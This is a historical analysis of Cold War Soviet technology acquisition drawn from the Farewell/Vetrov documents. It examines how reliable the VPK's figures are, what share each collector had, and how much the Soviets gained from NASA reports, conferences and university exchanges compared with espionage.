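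American analysts also added their own judgements. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, about 76 per cent of the acquisitions that the Soviets considered most significant were "probably" under some form of Western control. The Soviets chose the significant items, but the word "probably" suggests that Americans decided which of them were controlled. The National Academies panel gave a similar figure, 70 per cent, but presented it as the Soviets' own estimate. Unless the two figures come from different calculations, the two accounts can't both be right about who made the judgement.

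Other parts of the white paper probably rely little on Vetrov's documents. The paper reported that the Soviets had acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics. Most of it came through the separate trade diversion programme. The VPK's records did not cover that programme, so the count presumably rests on customs cases and other intelligence.

### Were the papers genuine?

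Some French and American officials suspected a trick. A few people in the French foreign intelligence service, which learned of the case only in 1983 or 1984, believed that the Soviets had planted Vetrov. Some professionals were surprised that one KGB officer could know 222 names, since the KGB kept its departments strictly apart. Americans had doubts because the papers forced them to change the guidance codes of their cruise missiles, which the Soviets might have intended.

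A deception of this kind would have required the KGB to sacrifice valuable agents. Oleson credits Vetrov's information with exposing Pierre Bourdiol, a French engineer who had given the KGB material on the Ariane rocket, and Manfred Rotsch, the head of planning at a West German aircraft company, who had supplied specifications of the Tornado fighter. The information also led to the arrest of Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who had spied for the Soviets for 20 years. AASSDN asks what Soviet objective could have been worth the loss of whole networks, and nobody has proposed a convincing one.

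Mitterrand came to suspect that the CIA had invented Farewell to see whether France would share the material. The two accounts of the CIA's role in Moscow differ. Oleson says the agency watched for KGB surveillance on the DST's behalf, while AASSDN denies that Americans did anything beyond supplying the camera and film. Even in Oleson's account, the CIA was helping with a source the French had already found. Farewell's execution also counts against both Mitterrand's theory and the theory that he was a KGB plant, since it shows that he existed and the KGB had no reason to shoot its own plant.

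### How far to trust the numbers

Genuine documents can still contain inflated figures. The National Academies panel warned that the people who wrote them may have exaggerated the programme's successes to impress their superiors. The VPK had to justify its fund, and the collectors had to defend their performance.

The temptation to exaggerate would have affected some figures more than others. Moscow logged each item on arrival, so a collector could not easily claim a machine he had never sent. The ministry that evaluated an item had less reason than the collector to call a poor specimen a success. The savings figures are the weakest, because they depend on guesses about what Soviet engineers would have spent without Western help.

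Even the claimed savings look modest next to the programme's budget. The two ministries that reported the most, for aviation and for armour and electro-optics, together claimed the equivalent of $800 million for 1976 to 1980. The smaller of their claims was at most $400 million, and the other ten ministries each claimed less, so all twelve claimed at most $4.8 billion. If the VPK reserved its usual $1.4 billion in each of those years, its fund came to $7 billion. This does not show that the programme lost money, because the fund was not necessarily all spent, and the savings figures probably excluded capital costs and covered only some acquisitions. But officials who were free to invent a number would probably have chosen one that exceeded their budget.

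American claims were far larger. According to an Air & Space Forces Association article, estimates presented to Congress put Soviet savings at well over $100 billion, over an unspecified number of years. Weiss, writing from memory or notes more than a decade later, reported that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requirements, whereas the VPK's figure for all collectors was half. He may have been counting requirements only partly met, or Line X may have done better than the other collectors. Either way, the Soviet records support the lower figure.

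The authorities also chose what to release. Of the thousands of requirements issued each year, the white paper reproduced three. It was meant to encourage stricter controls and better security in Western firms, which gave the authorities a reason to pick alarming examples. On the morning the white paper was released, Robert Gates of the CIA sent copies to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, and to a Senate aide, and told them that thousands more would go to defence contractors and foreign governments. In France, critics accused the DST of exaggerating the affair because the new government had questioned whether the service should exist.

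Officials chose which examples and totals to publish, and their selection could distort the examples more easily than the totals. The records cover only a few years at the end of détente, when trade and exchanges with the West were unusually open.

### The pipeline story

In January 1982 Weiss proposed to Casey that the CIA use Vetrov's lists to supply the KGB with the products it wanted, altered to pass inspection and later fail. Casey took the idea to Reagan, who approved it. Weiss wrote that faulty computer chips reached Soviet military equipment and that the Soviets installed flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, but he did not mention an explosion.

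That claim became widely known in 2004 through a William Safire column, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2004), that described a huge explosion in Siberia. Thomas Reed, a former member of Reagan's National Security Council staff, attributed the explosion to stolen Canadian control software that the CIA had rigged to raise the pressure in the pipeline. Oleson notes that the political scientist Thomas Rid found no media report from 1982 to confirm the explosion and judged the evidence too thin to prove it. Versions of the story date it anywhere from April to the end of October, a former KGB official has denied it, and the US government has released nothing to support it, so the explosion is best treated as unproven.

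If Weiss described the sabotage programme accurately, it would affect Soviet figures from 1982 onwards, since the VPK would have counted doctored chips as successes. It can't have affected the figures for 1976 to 1980.

### Had the Corson subpanel seen them?

The Farewell documents had been in Washington for months when the Corson panel's intelligence subpanel met officials in May and June 1982. No published source establishes whether the subpanel's members saw the documents, so what follows is inference.

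The best evidence that Deutch and colleagues had not seen the Farewell documents is their statement that they had seen no meaningful intelligence on how well the Soviets moved foreign technology into military use. The VPK's yearly report covered exactly that, with figures for projects helped and rubles saved. Members who had read it might have distrusted it, but they could hardly have written that they had seen nothing on the subject. An editor could have cut a reference to the papers from the published memorandum, but that would not have required the members to deny having seen such data.

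The CIA also had reasons to hold the papers back. Vetrov had missed his meetings since February, and in May and June nobody in the West knew whether the KGB had caught him. The CIA was beginning to feed altered products into Line X, and Casey had restricted knowledge of that operation even within the agency. The panel members' high clearances did not entitle them to every secret. In the CIA's *NAS Study* (1982), a note to Admiral Bobby Inman dated 29 March, the chairman of the interagency committee on technology transfer promised to help the panel but warned that security clearances were "still a problem".

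The panel's members may still have received conclusions drawn from Vetrov's papers. Their memorandum names the VPK as directing the collection effort, and every member was cleared to read the secret CIA report of February 1982. Inman's 70 per cent is also close to the 60 to 70 per cent of requirements that the VPK's report credited to the intelligence services. If he took his figure from Vetrov's papers, the panel was relying on a Soviet statistic without knowing it, and the later publication of the Soviet figures does not independently confirm his estimate.

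## What shares did the Soviet records give to each collector?

The VPK's reports credited the KGB, the GRU and their East European partners with delivering most of the Western technology that Soviet weapons-makers requested and received. The items they delivered were not necessarily secret or stolen.

From 1976 to 1980, collectors fully met more than 3,500 requirements, about half of them for the electronics and communications equipment industries. They sent home more than 30,000 pieces of hardware and over 400,000 technical documents. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Soviet industry claimed that this material saved it 1.4 billion rubles in research costs. That is less than the VPK's collection fund for those years.

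The white paper uses the figure 3,500 for two different counts. In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requirements a year, many carried over from earlier lists, and collectors met about a third of them in full or in part.

### The published shares

The 1985 white paper reported the share of met requirements that came from each of three groups of collectors. It also reported each group's share of the acquisitions that the Soviets judged most significant to their military research.

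| Collector | Share of all requirements fully met | Share of the most significant |
|---|---|---|
| KGB, GRU and East European intelligence services | 60–70% | about 90% |
| GKNT, Academy of Sciences and State Committee for Foreign Economic Relations | about 20% | about 5% |
| Ministry of Foreign Trade | about 15% | 9% |

The shares do not add up to 100 per cent because several agencies could get credit for the same requirement. For example, the KGB, the GRU and the trade ministry all received credit for the fibreglass manufacturing technology that the Soviets used in high-pressure air tanks for submarines. The CIA attributed much of the Soviets' success to "blending" what different organisations acquired, in a public report that the Congressional Research Service reprinted.

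The overlap matters most for the 90 per cent figure, which American analysts reached by subtracting from 100 per cent the share of acquisitions in which no intelligence service was involved. The figure therefore includes every acquisition in which an intelligence service played any part. If a trade official found a seller and negotiated the price, and a KGB officer only arranged the delivery, the acquisition would still count towards the 90 per cent.

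The trade ministry's 9 per cent may also describe what the VPK wanted most, rather than what Soviet engineers later found most useful. The white paper describes it as a share of the requirements identified as "most critical", and one of the sample requirements uses that phrase for the code A-1, which the VPK assigned before collection began. However, the white paper's chart of the most significant acquisitions also includes the trade ministry, so the two measures may be the same.

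The intelligence services' share also hides large differences between the services. For five of the twelve ministries, the GRU probably met between two and ten times as many requirements as the KGB:

- communications equipment, ten times as many
- projectiles and explosives, five times
- strategic missiles and space vehicles, five times
- nuclear weapons and lasers, twice
- radar and large computers, twice

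The white paper attributed the GRU's greater success to bolder methods, a stronger scientific orientation, more cover jobs close to technology and a clearer idea of what the ministries wanted. The KGB probably relied more than the GRU on East European partners for its results. Only the KGB had a specialist scientific department, so specialisation evidently mattered less than access.

### How often each group found something important

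The Soviets judged that 5 to 10 per cent of the 3,500 requirements they met, or 175 to 350, were the most significant for military research. Multiplying these totals by the published shares gives a rough yield for each group.

| Collector | Requirements met, 1976–80 | Most significant among them | Most significant per 100 met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence services | 2,100–2,450 | 158–315 | 6–15 |
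| GKNT, Academy and foreign economic relations committee | 700 | 9–18 | 1–3 |
| Ministry of Foreign Trade | 525 | 16–32 | 3–6 |
| All collectors | 3,500 | 175–350 | 5–10 |

The white paper gives the shares for the late 1970s and early 1980s together. These figures are based on the assumption that the same shares held for 1976 to 1980. The rows do not add up to the totals because collectors sometimes shared credit.

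The ranges are wide mainly because the Soviet estimate of the most significant requirements runs from 5 to 10 per cent. This uncertainty does not affect comparisons between groups. Dividing each group's share of the most significant acquisitions by its share of all requirements met gives its yield relative to the average, which is 1.3 to 1.5 for the intelligence services (90 divided by 70 or 60), 0.6 for the trade ministry and 0.25 for the three scientific and economic bodies. A requirement met by the intelligence services was therefore five to six times as likely to be among the most significant as one met by the scientific and economic bodies, and a little over twice as likely as one met by the trade ministry.

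Part of this gap comes from how the VPK assigned the work. It mostly sent the intelligence services after American and allied defence contractors, which held the most useful military information. The Soviets considered these contractors difficult targets because of their security. The trade ministry specialised in communications products and equipment for making microelectronics, and the VPK assigned it about 30 per cent of the hardware samples each year, more than any other collector. The scientific and economic bodies worked mainly for civilian industries.

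The intelligence services probably also got some credit that would otherwise have gone to the civilian bodies. The hundreds of KGB and GRU officers under cover in the trade ministry's offices sent everything they collected through their own services, so that those services would get the credit. When a scientist co-opted by the KGB brought home a useful paper, the KGB had a reason to report it as its own.

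Even so, American analysts called it surprising that the GKNT and its associated scientific and economic bodies were the third main collector. These bodies accounted for a fifth of the requirements met but only about a twentieth of the important results, or 9 to 18 acquisitions in five years.

That 5 per cent supports the Corson panel's conclusion about open science mainly as it applies to scientific visitors, since these bodies sent many of them and gained little of importance. It is much weaker evidence about scientific publications, because anyone could collect those, including the KGB.

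### How secret was the material?

American analysts estimated that the Soviets acquired about 100,000 Western documents a year and that about 90 per cent of these were unclassified. Of the unclassified documents, 10 to 20 per cent were restricted in some other way, because a company kept them private or because they fell under export rules or other government controls. That makes roughly 10,000 classified documents a year, 9,000 to 18,000 that were unclassified but restricted, and 72,000 to 81,000 with no restriction.

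The intelligence services must have collected many of the unrestricted documents. According to the white paper, they accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of "all materials collected" each year. If that share holds for documents, they delivered at least 60,000 a year. Even if these included every classified or restricted document, at most 28,000 altogether, at least 32,000 would still have been unrestricted, which is more than half of the 60,000.

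This calculation depends on an ambiguous phrase. The text refers to "materials", but the chart it cites counts requirements. The collectors obtained 430,000 items and met 3,500 requirements, which is more than 120 items for each requirement met, although some of the items must have gone towards requirements that were never fully met. The white paper also says that most VPK requirements for technology appear to have been for hardware only. A count of requirements therefore gives more weight to hardware than a count of items, which were mostly documents. If the analysts meant requirements, their figure of 60 to 70 per cent reveals little about who collected the documents.

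The most significant acquisitions provide a second test, which does not depend on the meaning of "materials". About 70 per cent of them were probably classified, embargoed, export-controlled or otherwise controlled by a Western government, so about 30 per cent were free of government controls. One poorly reproduced copy of the white paper appears to put the first figure at 76 per cent, but the clearer copy that Gates sent out has 70, the same number that the National Academies published in 1987.

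The intelligence services helped to collect all but about 10 per cent of the most significant acquisitions. Even if all of that 10 per cent was uncontrolled, it would account for only 10 of the 30 percentage points of uncontrolled acquisitions, so an intelligence service must have helped to collect the other 20. That comes to between 35 and 70 acquisitions over the five years. Between about a fifth and a third of the most important acquisitions credited to the intelligence services were therefore not under government control.

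Some of these items may still have been stolen, because the 70 per cent refers to government controls and a company's unpublished design could fall into the uncontrolled 30 per cent. Other items were hardware on open sale, and some were clearly public. For example, the GRU received credit for the papers of an international radar conference, which the Soviets applied to a radar for detecting aircraft.

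The Soviets could obtain even government-controlled items legally, because CoCom could grant exceptions. Hanson reports in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin* that CoCom members were considering about 100 proposed deals a week in 1985. He notes that CoCom approved advanced machine tools for the AvtoVAZ car factory after apparently deciding that the Soviets could not adapt them for other uses. An item's legal status could also change. Until 1980 the Soviets could legally buy hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon. After Western governments restricted it, the Soviets obtained it by diversion.

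### How many open documents did the Soviets use?

Soviet military research projects used about half of the hardware acquired each year, but only about 20 per cent of the documents, or 20,000 out of 100,000. Only about 10,000 of the documents acquired were classified, so at least 10,000 of those used must have been unclassified.

The minimum is much lower for unrestricted documents. The Soviets may have used every classified document and also every unclassified document under some other restriction, of which there were 9,000 to 18,000. If there were 9,000, at least 1,000 of the 20,000 documents used must have been unrestricted, but if there were 18,000, there need not have been any. If *U* is the number of documents used, *C* the number classified and *R* the number otherwise restricted, the minimum number of unrestricted documents used is *U* − *C* − *R*, or zero if that is negative.

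The figure is only a minimum, and the answer varies greatly with the assumed rate of use. The table compares three assumptions, each of which gives 20,000 documents used a year.

| Kind of document | Acquired a year | Used, if restricted documents came first | Used, if the Soviets used half the restricted ones | Used, if they used every kind equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
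| Unclassified but restricted | 9,000–18,000 | 9,000–10,000 | 4,500–9,000 | 1,800–3,600 |
| Unrestricted | 72,000–81,000 | 0–1,000 | 6,000–10,500 | 14,400–16,200 |

The Soviets probably used some unrestricted documents in military projects, but a smaller share of them than of the classified and restricted ones, which would mean several thousand unrestricted documents a year. If they had used none, they would have had to use at least 71 per cent of the classified and restricted documents (20,000 out of 28,000). That is hard to believe, because they used only about half of the hardware, which an engineer had usually asked for specifically. They are also unlikely to have used every kind of document equally, since a ministry would probably take more interest in a secret weapons report than in a typical public one.

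That estimate does not show how valuable those documents were, because a complete set of radar designs counts the same as a minor test report, and the white paper does not divide the claimed savings between open and secret documents. The percentages are also rounded. American analysts estimated the unclassified share and judged that the intelligence services "probably" provided about 10,000 classified documents a year.

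The published figures therefore show who collected the material and, less precisely, how restricted it was. None of them measures how the Soviets obtained it, and the CIA gave no number with its February 1982 claim about method.

### How other accounts used the figures

*Soviet Radar Allegedly Stolen From U.S*, a *Washington Post* article (Weisskopf, 1985), misreported the numbers. It stated that Soviet and East European intelligence agents "netted" about half of the hardware and a fifth of the 400,000 documents that the Soviets had targeted. In fact, Soviet engineers used those proportions of the hardware and documents that all the collectors had already acquired. A reader would have concluded that the intelligence services obtained only 80,000 documents in five years, and might have thought that all 80,000 were stolen.

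The white paper said that about 70 per cent of the most significant items were subject to export controls. In 1987 the National Academies panel mistakenly wrote that, according to the Soviets, about 70 per cent of "the items acquired in the West" were. The broader claim can't be right if the document figures are even roughly correct. Classified and restricted documents came to at most 28,000 a year. Even if all the hardware, up to 10,000 pieces a year, was controlled, that makes at most 38,000 controlled items out of 110,000, or about 35 per cent. The panel's successor repeated the broader claim in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991).

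The Soviets spent much of their effort collecting material that the West did not restrict, although most of their best results came from material under export control. This difference matters for policy because applying the 70 per cent figure to everything they collected would wrongly suggest that they spent most of their effort getting round Western restrictions.

An article published by the Air & Space Forces Association in December 1984, nine months before the white paper, put the KGB and GRU's share of the most significant items at about 70 per cent, not 90. It drew on what American intelligence officials were then disclosing. Its figure may leave out the East European services or the acquisitions that several agencies shared, both of which the white paper's 90 per cent includes. The two accounts probably drew on the same records, so the 20-point difference suggests that the share depends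 heavily on what counts as a contribution.

Officials at the white paper's release also spoke sometimes of who collected the technology and sometimes of how. The CIA had directed the study, with contributions from 22 agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup*. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger blamed Kremlin intelligence agents' access to Western technology. Officials at the same event complained that the Soviets monitored scientific conferences and sought unclassified as well as classified material. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, criticised NASA for publishing too freely, which arresting spies would not have changed.

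People who had read the programme's Soviet papers also emphasised different things. Hanson saw some of the files in the mid-1980s and used them as evidence of military and industrial espionage. *How the Secrets Moved East*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a French official who had studied Vetrov's papers said Soviet spies drew largely on open sources. The two views are compatible because the same officers did both kinds of work. The official's remark also fits the white paper's estimate that 90 per cent of the documents were unclassified.

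Hanson classifies channels by whether the technology's owner took part in the transfer. He calls purchases of machinery and licences "negotiable" channels, because they need a willing seller. Copying, reverse engineering (working back from a finished machine to its design) and industrial espionage are "non-negotiable", because the owner takes no part and often doesn't know. This classification is closer to a measure of method than anything in the white paper, but it is hard to apply to the VPK shares. A ministry that lawfully bought a machine and then copied it would have used both kinds of channel. A journal article fits neither, since its author publishes willingly but makes no deal with the reader.

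Hanson also points out that the Soviet Union traded more with the West after Stalin's death in 1953, and negotiable channels became more important. The VPK's statistics leave out most of the machinery that civilian factories bought. They also leave out the GKNT's separate requirements for American university research, which were mostly for fundamental science. Both omissions make lawful and open channels look smaller than they were in the whole Soviet effort, although their effect on military technology is harder to judge.

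The 1987 National Academies panel identified the main weakness in the data when it wrote that judging the policy significance of Soviet collection would require the intelligence agencies to distinguish better between "espionage, diversion, or open acquisition". The panel needed that distinction because it was reviewing export controls, which can hinder diversion but do little against espionage. It argued that successful Soviet espionage could not justify tighter controls on dual-use products. Similarly, a 90 per cent share that isn't broken down by channel can't justify limits on scientific publication.

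The panel still reported a ranking of the channels by senior Western intelligence officials, who considered espionage the most valuable to the Soviet military, followed by diversion and then uncontrolled technology. The officials had seen secret evidence, but their ranking was a judgement and did not come from a count that the panel could publish. The 1991 panel concluded that diversion and legal sales had become the main methods by 1990, but it was describing the majority of successful acquisitions rather than their value, so the two panels do not necessarily disagree. The 1991 panel added that no comparable unclassified source had appeared since the Farewell papers, which left the VPK's figures for the late 1970s and early 1980s as the only public statistics from the Soviet side.

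## What did the Soviets gain from open publications, conferences and universities?

American intelligence agencies believed that the Soviet space effort gained more from what the United States published than from what the Soviets stole. This is the strongest evidence against the Corson panel's view that open science had done the United States very little harm. The agencies' judgement appears in a top-secret estimate of November 1984, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Potential for the Transfer of US Space Technology to the Soviet Union* (1984), which the government declassified in 2021. They reported that each stolen item tended to do more for Soviet military programmes, but that open publications had helped the space effort more overall because the Soviets collected far more material openly than covertly.

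The agencies had no obvious motive to exaggerate the value of publications. They wrote the estimate to warn that joint space projects with Western Europe and Japan would leak controlled technology, and discussing freely available American reports distracted from that warning. But space research was unusually open. Since 1958 Congress had required NASA, a civilian agency, to share its results as widely as practicable, while the armed services had no such duty for their work on missile guidance or submarines.

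### NASA's reports and the Soviet shuttle

More of the unclassified NASA reports that the Soviets collected concerned the space shuttle than any other subject. According to the Director of Central Intelligence, the Soviets had a great deal of shuttle data by 1971, but the Central Institute of Aviation Engine Building took little interest in it. In 1973 the institute was translating hundreds of English-language documents on the shuttle, many of them detailed and full of charts. U.S. intelligence agencies concluded from the translations and from construction at Soviet factories that Moscow had decided in 1973 or 1974 to copy the American orbiter, the winged craft that carries the crew, with some changes.

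The account rests on a source whose identity is still secret, and the agencies inferred the date of the decision. The account suggests that publication alone gave the Soviets little. The institute ignored the shuttle data for about two years, and its translators presumably started on it only when someone senior wanted a shuttle.

After that the reports were useful. They covered airframe design, including computer programs for analysing it, materials, flight computers and propulsion. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, they saved Soviet industry years of research and testing and millions of rubles. The Soviets did not normally start a new system until they were sure of all the technology in it, but they trusted Western data enough to adopt much of it without the long tests they required of their own. This counts against the Corson panel's argument that published work rarely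 contains what a weapons factory needs. A designer can use a wind-tunnel result the same day to choose a shape, even though he can't learn from it how to make a heat-resistant tile.

In June 1982, while the panel was at work, NASA released measurements of surface heating from the shuttle's second and third flights. The Director of Central Intelligence reported NASA's estimate that the data could save the Soviets $750 million in research costs and a good deal of time. Savings that large are hard to believe. By the Soviets' own count, everything the twelve ministries acquired from 1976 to 1980 saved them about $2.2 billion, at the exchange rate the 1985 white paper used for research savings, and this one release would have been worth a third of that. NASA's estimate was probably based on what the measurements had cost the United States.

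The military gain is also doubtful. The Soviet shuttle, Buran, flew only once, without a crew, in November 1988, about 15 years after the translators began work. The Soviet forces never used it, though work on its heat shield may have helped other projects.

### Weapons reports for sale

Government agencies other than NASA also published engineering reports. The National Technical Information Service, the government's clearing house for them, listed documents on the design, evaluation and testing of the Sidewinder missile, the F-15 fighter, the B-52 bomber and the Redeye, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. The Office of the Secretary of Defense complained that Soviet collectors could find and order such reports faster through electronic databases.

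There is less evidence of what the Soviets did with this material than for the shuttle. A catalogue entry shows only that a report was available, and the Soviets had copied the Sidewinder long before. The CIA wrote in its 1982 report, which the Congressional Research Service reprinted, that the Soviet SA-7 missile had many features of the Redeye, but it did not say where the Soviets had learned of them.

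Officials worried less about any single report than about the whole collection. The Pentagon argued that unclassified abstracts, taken together, might reveal the strengths and weaknesses of American strategic forces. The CIA had similarly argued in 1982 that open documents became significant once the Soviets gathered them on a massive scale and processed them centrally for weapons designers and countermeasures specialists. This is plausible. Suppose one report gives the wavelength at which a missile's seeker works, a second describes its failures in rain, and a third gives its tightest turn. None of them is worth classifying, but an engineer building a decoy would want all three. However, neither the CIA nor the Pentagon described a case in which the Soviets had pieced together a secret this way.

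The Pentagon proposed screening every entry and either removing sensitive reports or showing them only to American and allied defence contractors. It admitted that this might slow American research, because American engineers relied on the same databases.

### Thirty-five conferences

In the late 1970s the VPK named at least 35 conferences around the world where its collectors might find data for military projects. Their subjects included lasers, engines, microelectronics and marine technology. The VPK chose them in advance, so the Soviets were not relying only on what travelling scientists brought home. The Office of the Secretary of Defense ranked seven conferences by their value to the Soviets.

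| Conference | What it helped the Soviets with | Collector |
|---|---|---|
| International Radar Conference | Circuit designs for satellite radars and over-the-horizon aircraft radars | GRU |
| Conference on Integrated Optics | A new category of optical devices for fibre-optic communications | KGB |
| Conference of the Aerospace and Electronic Systems Society | A radar for detecting low-flying targets | KGB |
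| International Conference on Radar | Overcoming jamming and detecting distant aircraft | GRU |
| Conference on Nontraditional Energy Transformation Systems | Nuclear reactors for use in space | KGB |
| Conference on Millimetric and Submillimetric Equipment | Proximity fuzes, which set off a shell or missile near its target | KGB |
| Symposium on Solar Energy Conversion | Coatings for the solar components of spacecraft | GRU |

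The International Radar Conference, at the top of the list, is the strongest evidence against the panel. The GRU obtained documents from it that improved Soviet circuit designs for synthetic aperture radar, which combines the echoes a moving antenna receives along its path to get the sharpness of a much larger antenna. The white paper describes the use inconsistently. Its text mentions radars on satellites and over-the-horizon radars for aircraft, while a table lists a synthetic aperture radar for detecting aircraft under tactical forces. The Soviets may have used the documents in two ways, or an American editor may have summarised one use badly.

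The white paper gives no separate saving for this conference. The Soviets estimated that the material the KGB and GRU took from the conferences, chiefly the first three, saved millions of rubles in long-range military research. American analysts equated this to about 100 man-years of work. That is small for the programme. Documents on the F-18 fighter's radar alone probably saved more than 1,000 man-years. Even if "millions" meant 10 million rubles, the conferences would account for less than 1 per cent of the 1.4 billion rubles that Soviet industry claimed to have saved from 1976 to 1980.

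Counting important acquisitions gives conferences a slightly larger share. If each of the seven conferences filled one of the 175 to 350 requirements that the Soviets judged most significant in those years, conferences filled 2 to 4 per cent of them.

Savings are also a poor measure of what a conference paper contributes. The VPK valued acquisitions that redirected research or started a new project above those that shortened existing work. The integrated optics papers helped Soviet engineers find ways to make a kind of device that was new to them, and such an idea may save no labour on projects already under way. Conferences therefore probably contributed more than the 100 man-years saved, though nobody has published a better figure.

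KGB or GRU officers collected the material from all seven conferences, so it is not part of the 5 per cent of significant acquisitions that the Soviets credited to their scientific and economic bodies.

### Universities on the VPK's list

According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Soviet collection orders named about 20 American universities in the late 1970s and more than 60 in the early 1980s. The intelligence agencies had told the Corson panel that Soviet interest in universities was growing, and they were right about that.

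The total includes universities that Moscow wanted for civilian science. The white paper maps many of the universities in the total, and only about 40 per cent of those mapped had appeared on the VPK's military lists over the previous decade or so. If the map covers roughly the same 60, about 25 of them were military targets.

The VPK mostly wanted applied technology and engineering from universities. It named Carnegie-Mellon, Cincinnati, Kentucky, Michigan, Wisconsin and MIT as sources on high-temperature alloys and on making parts from powdered metal. It looked to Caltech, Princeton and Stanford for research on supersonic flight, and to Kansas, Ohio State and Penn State for hydraulic controls suited to aircraft and the Soviet shuttle. The panel had based its reassurance on basic science, and much of this work fell outside that category. The work on alloys and powdered metals was close to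 the research on production processes that the panel had marked as a possible exception.

Some of these universities also did a lot of military work. MIT was the Pentagon's 71st largest contractor in 1983, but the Soviets named it as a source of technology more often than all but 12 of the top hundred contractors. A request that named MIT might therefore have been for a thesis in the library or for a restricted report to the Air Force, and only the thesis would count as open science.

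These figures show what the Soviets wanted, but there is much less evidence about what they received. *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986), a policy paper opposing the exchanges, claims that, by the US government's own estimate, the Soviets used scientific exchanges with the United States to obtain information on composite materials for missiles, acoustic data for submarine sonars, and lasers. But the 1985 white paper it cites credits these acquisitions to the GKNT, the Academy of Sciences and the foreign economic relations committee, which collected worldwide, and does not say that any of them came from an exchange or an American campus.

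### Visitors and what they studied

The Soviets tried to send visitors to study sensitive subjects. The International Research and Exchanges Board (IREX), an American body that ran exchanges with the Soviet bloc, had a programme for graduate students and young faculty. In a 1982 report, which the Congressional Research Service reprinted, the CIA said that more than a third of the 50 proposals under this programme in each of the previous two years had been "completely unacceptable" because of the technology the United States stood to lose. Many others needed changes or limits on access.

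These figures are far higher than the roughly two in 100 programmes that seriously worried COMEX, the committee that screened visitors. But COMEX covered every kind of visit, while the IREX programme brought young scientists for research stays. The CIA's figures are good evidence of Soviet intentions but poor evidence of how much technology was lost, since officials identified the problem before the visitors arrived.

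Some visitors studied militarily useful subjects. The 1986 policy paper names Sergei Gubin, of an engineering physics institute in Moscow, who studied fuel-air explosives at the University of Michigan in 1976 and 1977 under a professor who advised the US Navy on them. He is probably the unnamed visitor in the CIA's report. The CIA wrote that this visitor "almost certainly" went home to work on related weapons, whereas the policy paper states this as fact. Kirill Rozhdestvenskiy, of the Leningrad Shipbuilding Institute, spent 1979 and 1980 at Michigan studying craft that fly just above the surface on a cushion of air, which had interested the Soviet military for some time. Neither account identifies a Soviet weapon that resulted from these visits.

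The policy paper also counts 36 IREX visitors over the previous decade from ten institutes known for military research, and treats them as proof of a military bias. But IREX hosted about 1,770 Soviets between 1958 and 1983, or roughly 70 a year, so the 36 would be about 5 per cent of a decade's visitors. That share may be too low, because the paper argues that Moscow preferred to send people from the Academy of Sciences and the universities, whose military connections were harder to see, but it is still a small figure on which to base a claim of bias.

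The Office of the Secretary of Defense found a rough pattern in which the universities that the VPK named most often for military research also tended to host more Soviet-bloc scientists with relevant backgrounds. Moscow could have sent these scientists to fill requirements, but it is equally possible that MIT, for example, attracted both the VPK's collectors and visiting engineers because it was very good at engineering. The Pentagon conceded that it had little data showing that specific scientists had orders to collect for military projects.

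Ten months earlier the Director of Central Intelligence had written that all Soviet and East European technical delegations were used for intelligence collection. Both statements can be true if delegates mostly answered questions after they got home. A scientist who reports on what he saw is useful to an intelligence service, but less dangerous than one sent to collect specific information.

The policy paper quotes Arthur Alexander of the Rand Corporation, who thought, like the Corson panel, that transferring know-how required personal contact. He added that it often took a dedicated effort by both sides. Visits were therefore the most likely way for the Soviets to acquire know-how, but American officials screened them, and opportunities for them shrank in the early 1980s. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan let the agreements on science and technology, energy and space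 lapse. He and Gorbachev did not sign a new exchange agreement until the Geneva summit in November 1985.

Other Western countries were more welcoming. France and the Soviet Union ran more than 75 joint space projects over two decades, according to the Director of Central Intelligence, and one of them gave the Soviets components of PIRAMIG, an imaging system that flew on the Salyut-7 space station. The Corson panel's study did not cover cases like this.

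### How open sources guided covert collection

Published reports were an obvious place for Soviet design bureaux to find the firms and people they named in their requirements. The Director of Central Intelligence wrote that when open sources, exchanges and legal purchases could not satisfy a requirement, it became a target for illegal purchase or espionage. Open literature thus helped the Soviets decide what to look for and reduced how much they had to steal.

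The sheer volume of published literature made it an imperfect guide. The 1986 policy paper points out that Soviet readers could not easily tell from journals alone which lines of American research were promising, or which laboratories and people were worth watching. A visitor who worked among American scientists could find out, and Moscow could use what he learned to plan later thefts. Some of the known collectors on Western campuses also looked for scientists whom the Soviets might recruit as agents, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The VPK's statistics don't show how common this kind of help was, because nobody would list it as an acquisition.

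The Soviets used both open and covert routes to collect information on the shuttle. Translators worked through hundreds of public reports. The VPK approved more than 50,000 rubles, or about $140,000, for documents on the orbiter's control system, which suggests that no clearing house sold them. The KGB received credit for documents on the shuttle's systems and heat shielding, some of which may have been public. Soviet spies treated NASA's headquarters and three of its research centres as prime targets for classified and proprietary information. Nobody outside Moscow could have said how much of the finished vehicle came from each route, and the engineers who built it may not have known either.

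This makes open literature more important than its direct uses suggest, but less publication might not have meant much less theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that published reports pointed collectors to 60 of every 100 items they stole, and that they would have learned of 50 of those anyway from trade fairs, advertisements or the weapons themselves. Publication would then have made the difference for only ten items. No source gives the real numbers, but the Soviets would have known about the most famous American weapons without journal articles.

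### How much of this contradicts the Corson panel?

Whether "very little" was right for space technology depends on whether the NASA documents count as open scientific communication. They arguably do, because the panel included the scientific literature in its definition and its intelligence subpanel mentioned the reports that the government's clearing house sold. If so, the panel's finding was wrong for space technology. But the panel's reasons concerned academic research, which it thought was slow to reach weapons and short on practical detail. Those reasons don't apply to a contractor's report for NASA, which engineers wrote for other engineers building a spacecraft. The panel had barely examined such reports, and its reassurance should not extend to them.

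The evidence on conference papers contradicts one of the panel's statements but not its main conclusion. The panel wrote that it had seen no documented example of a critical loss through open scientific communication. By 1985 the Pentagon had published several examples of loss, and the Soviets had ranked some conference data among their most significant acquisitions, whether or not an American would have called the losses critical. But conference papers accounted for 2 to 4 per cent of the significant acquisitions and under 1 per cent of the savings, which is consistent with the panel's conclusion of "very little".

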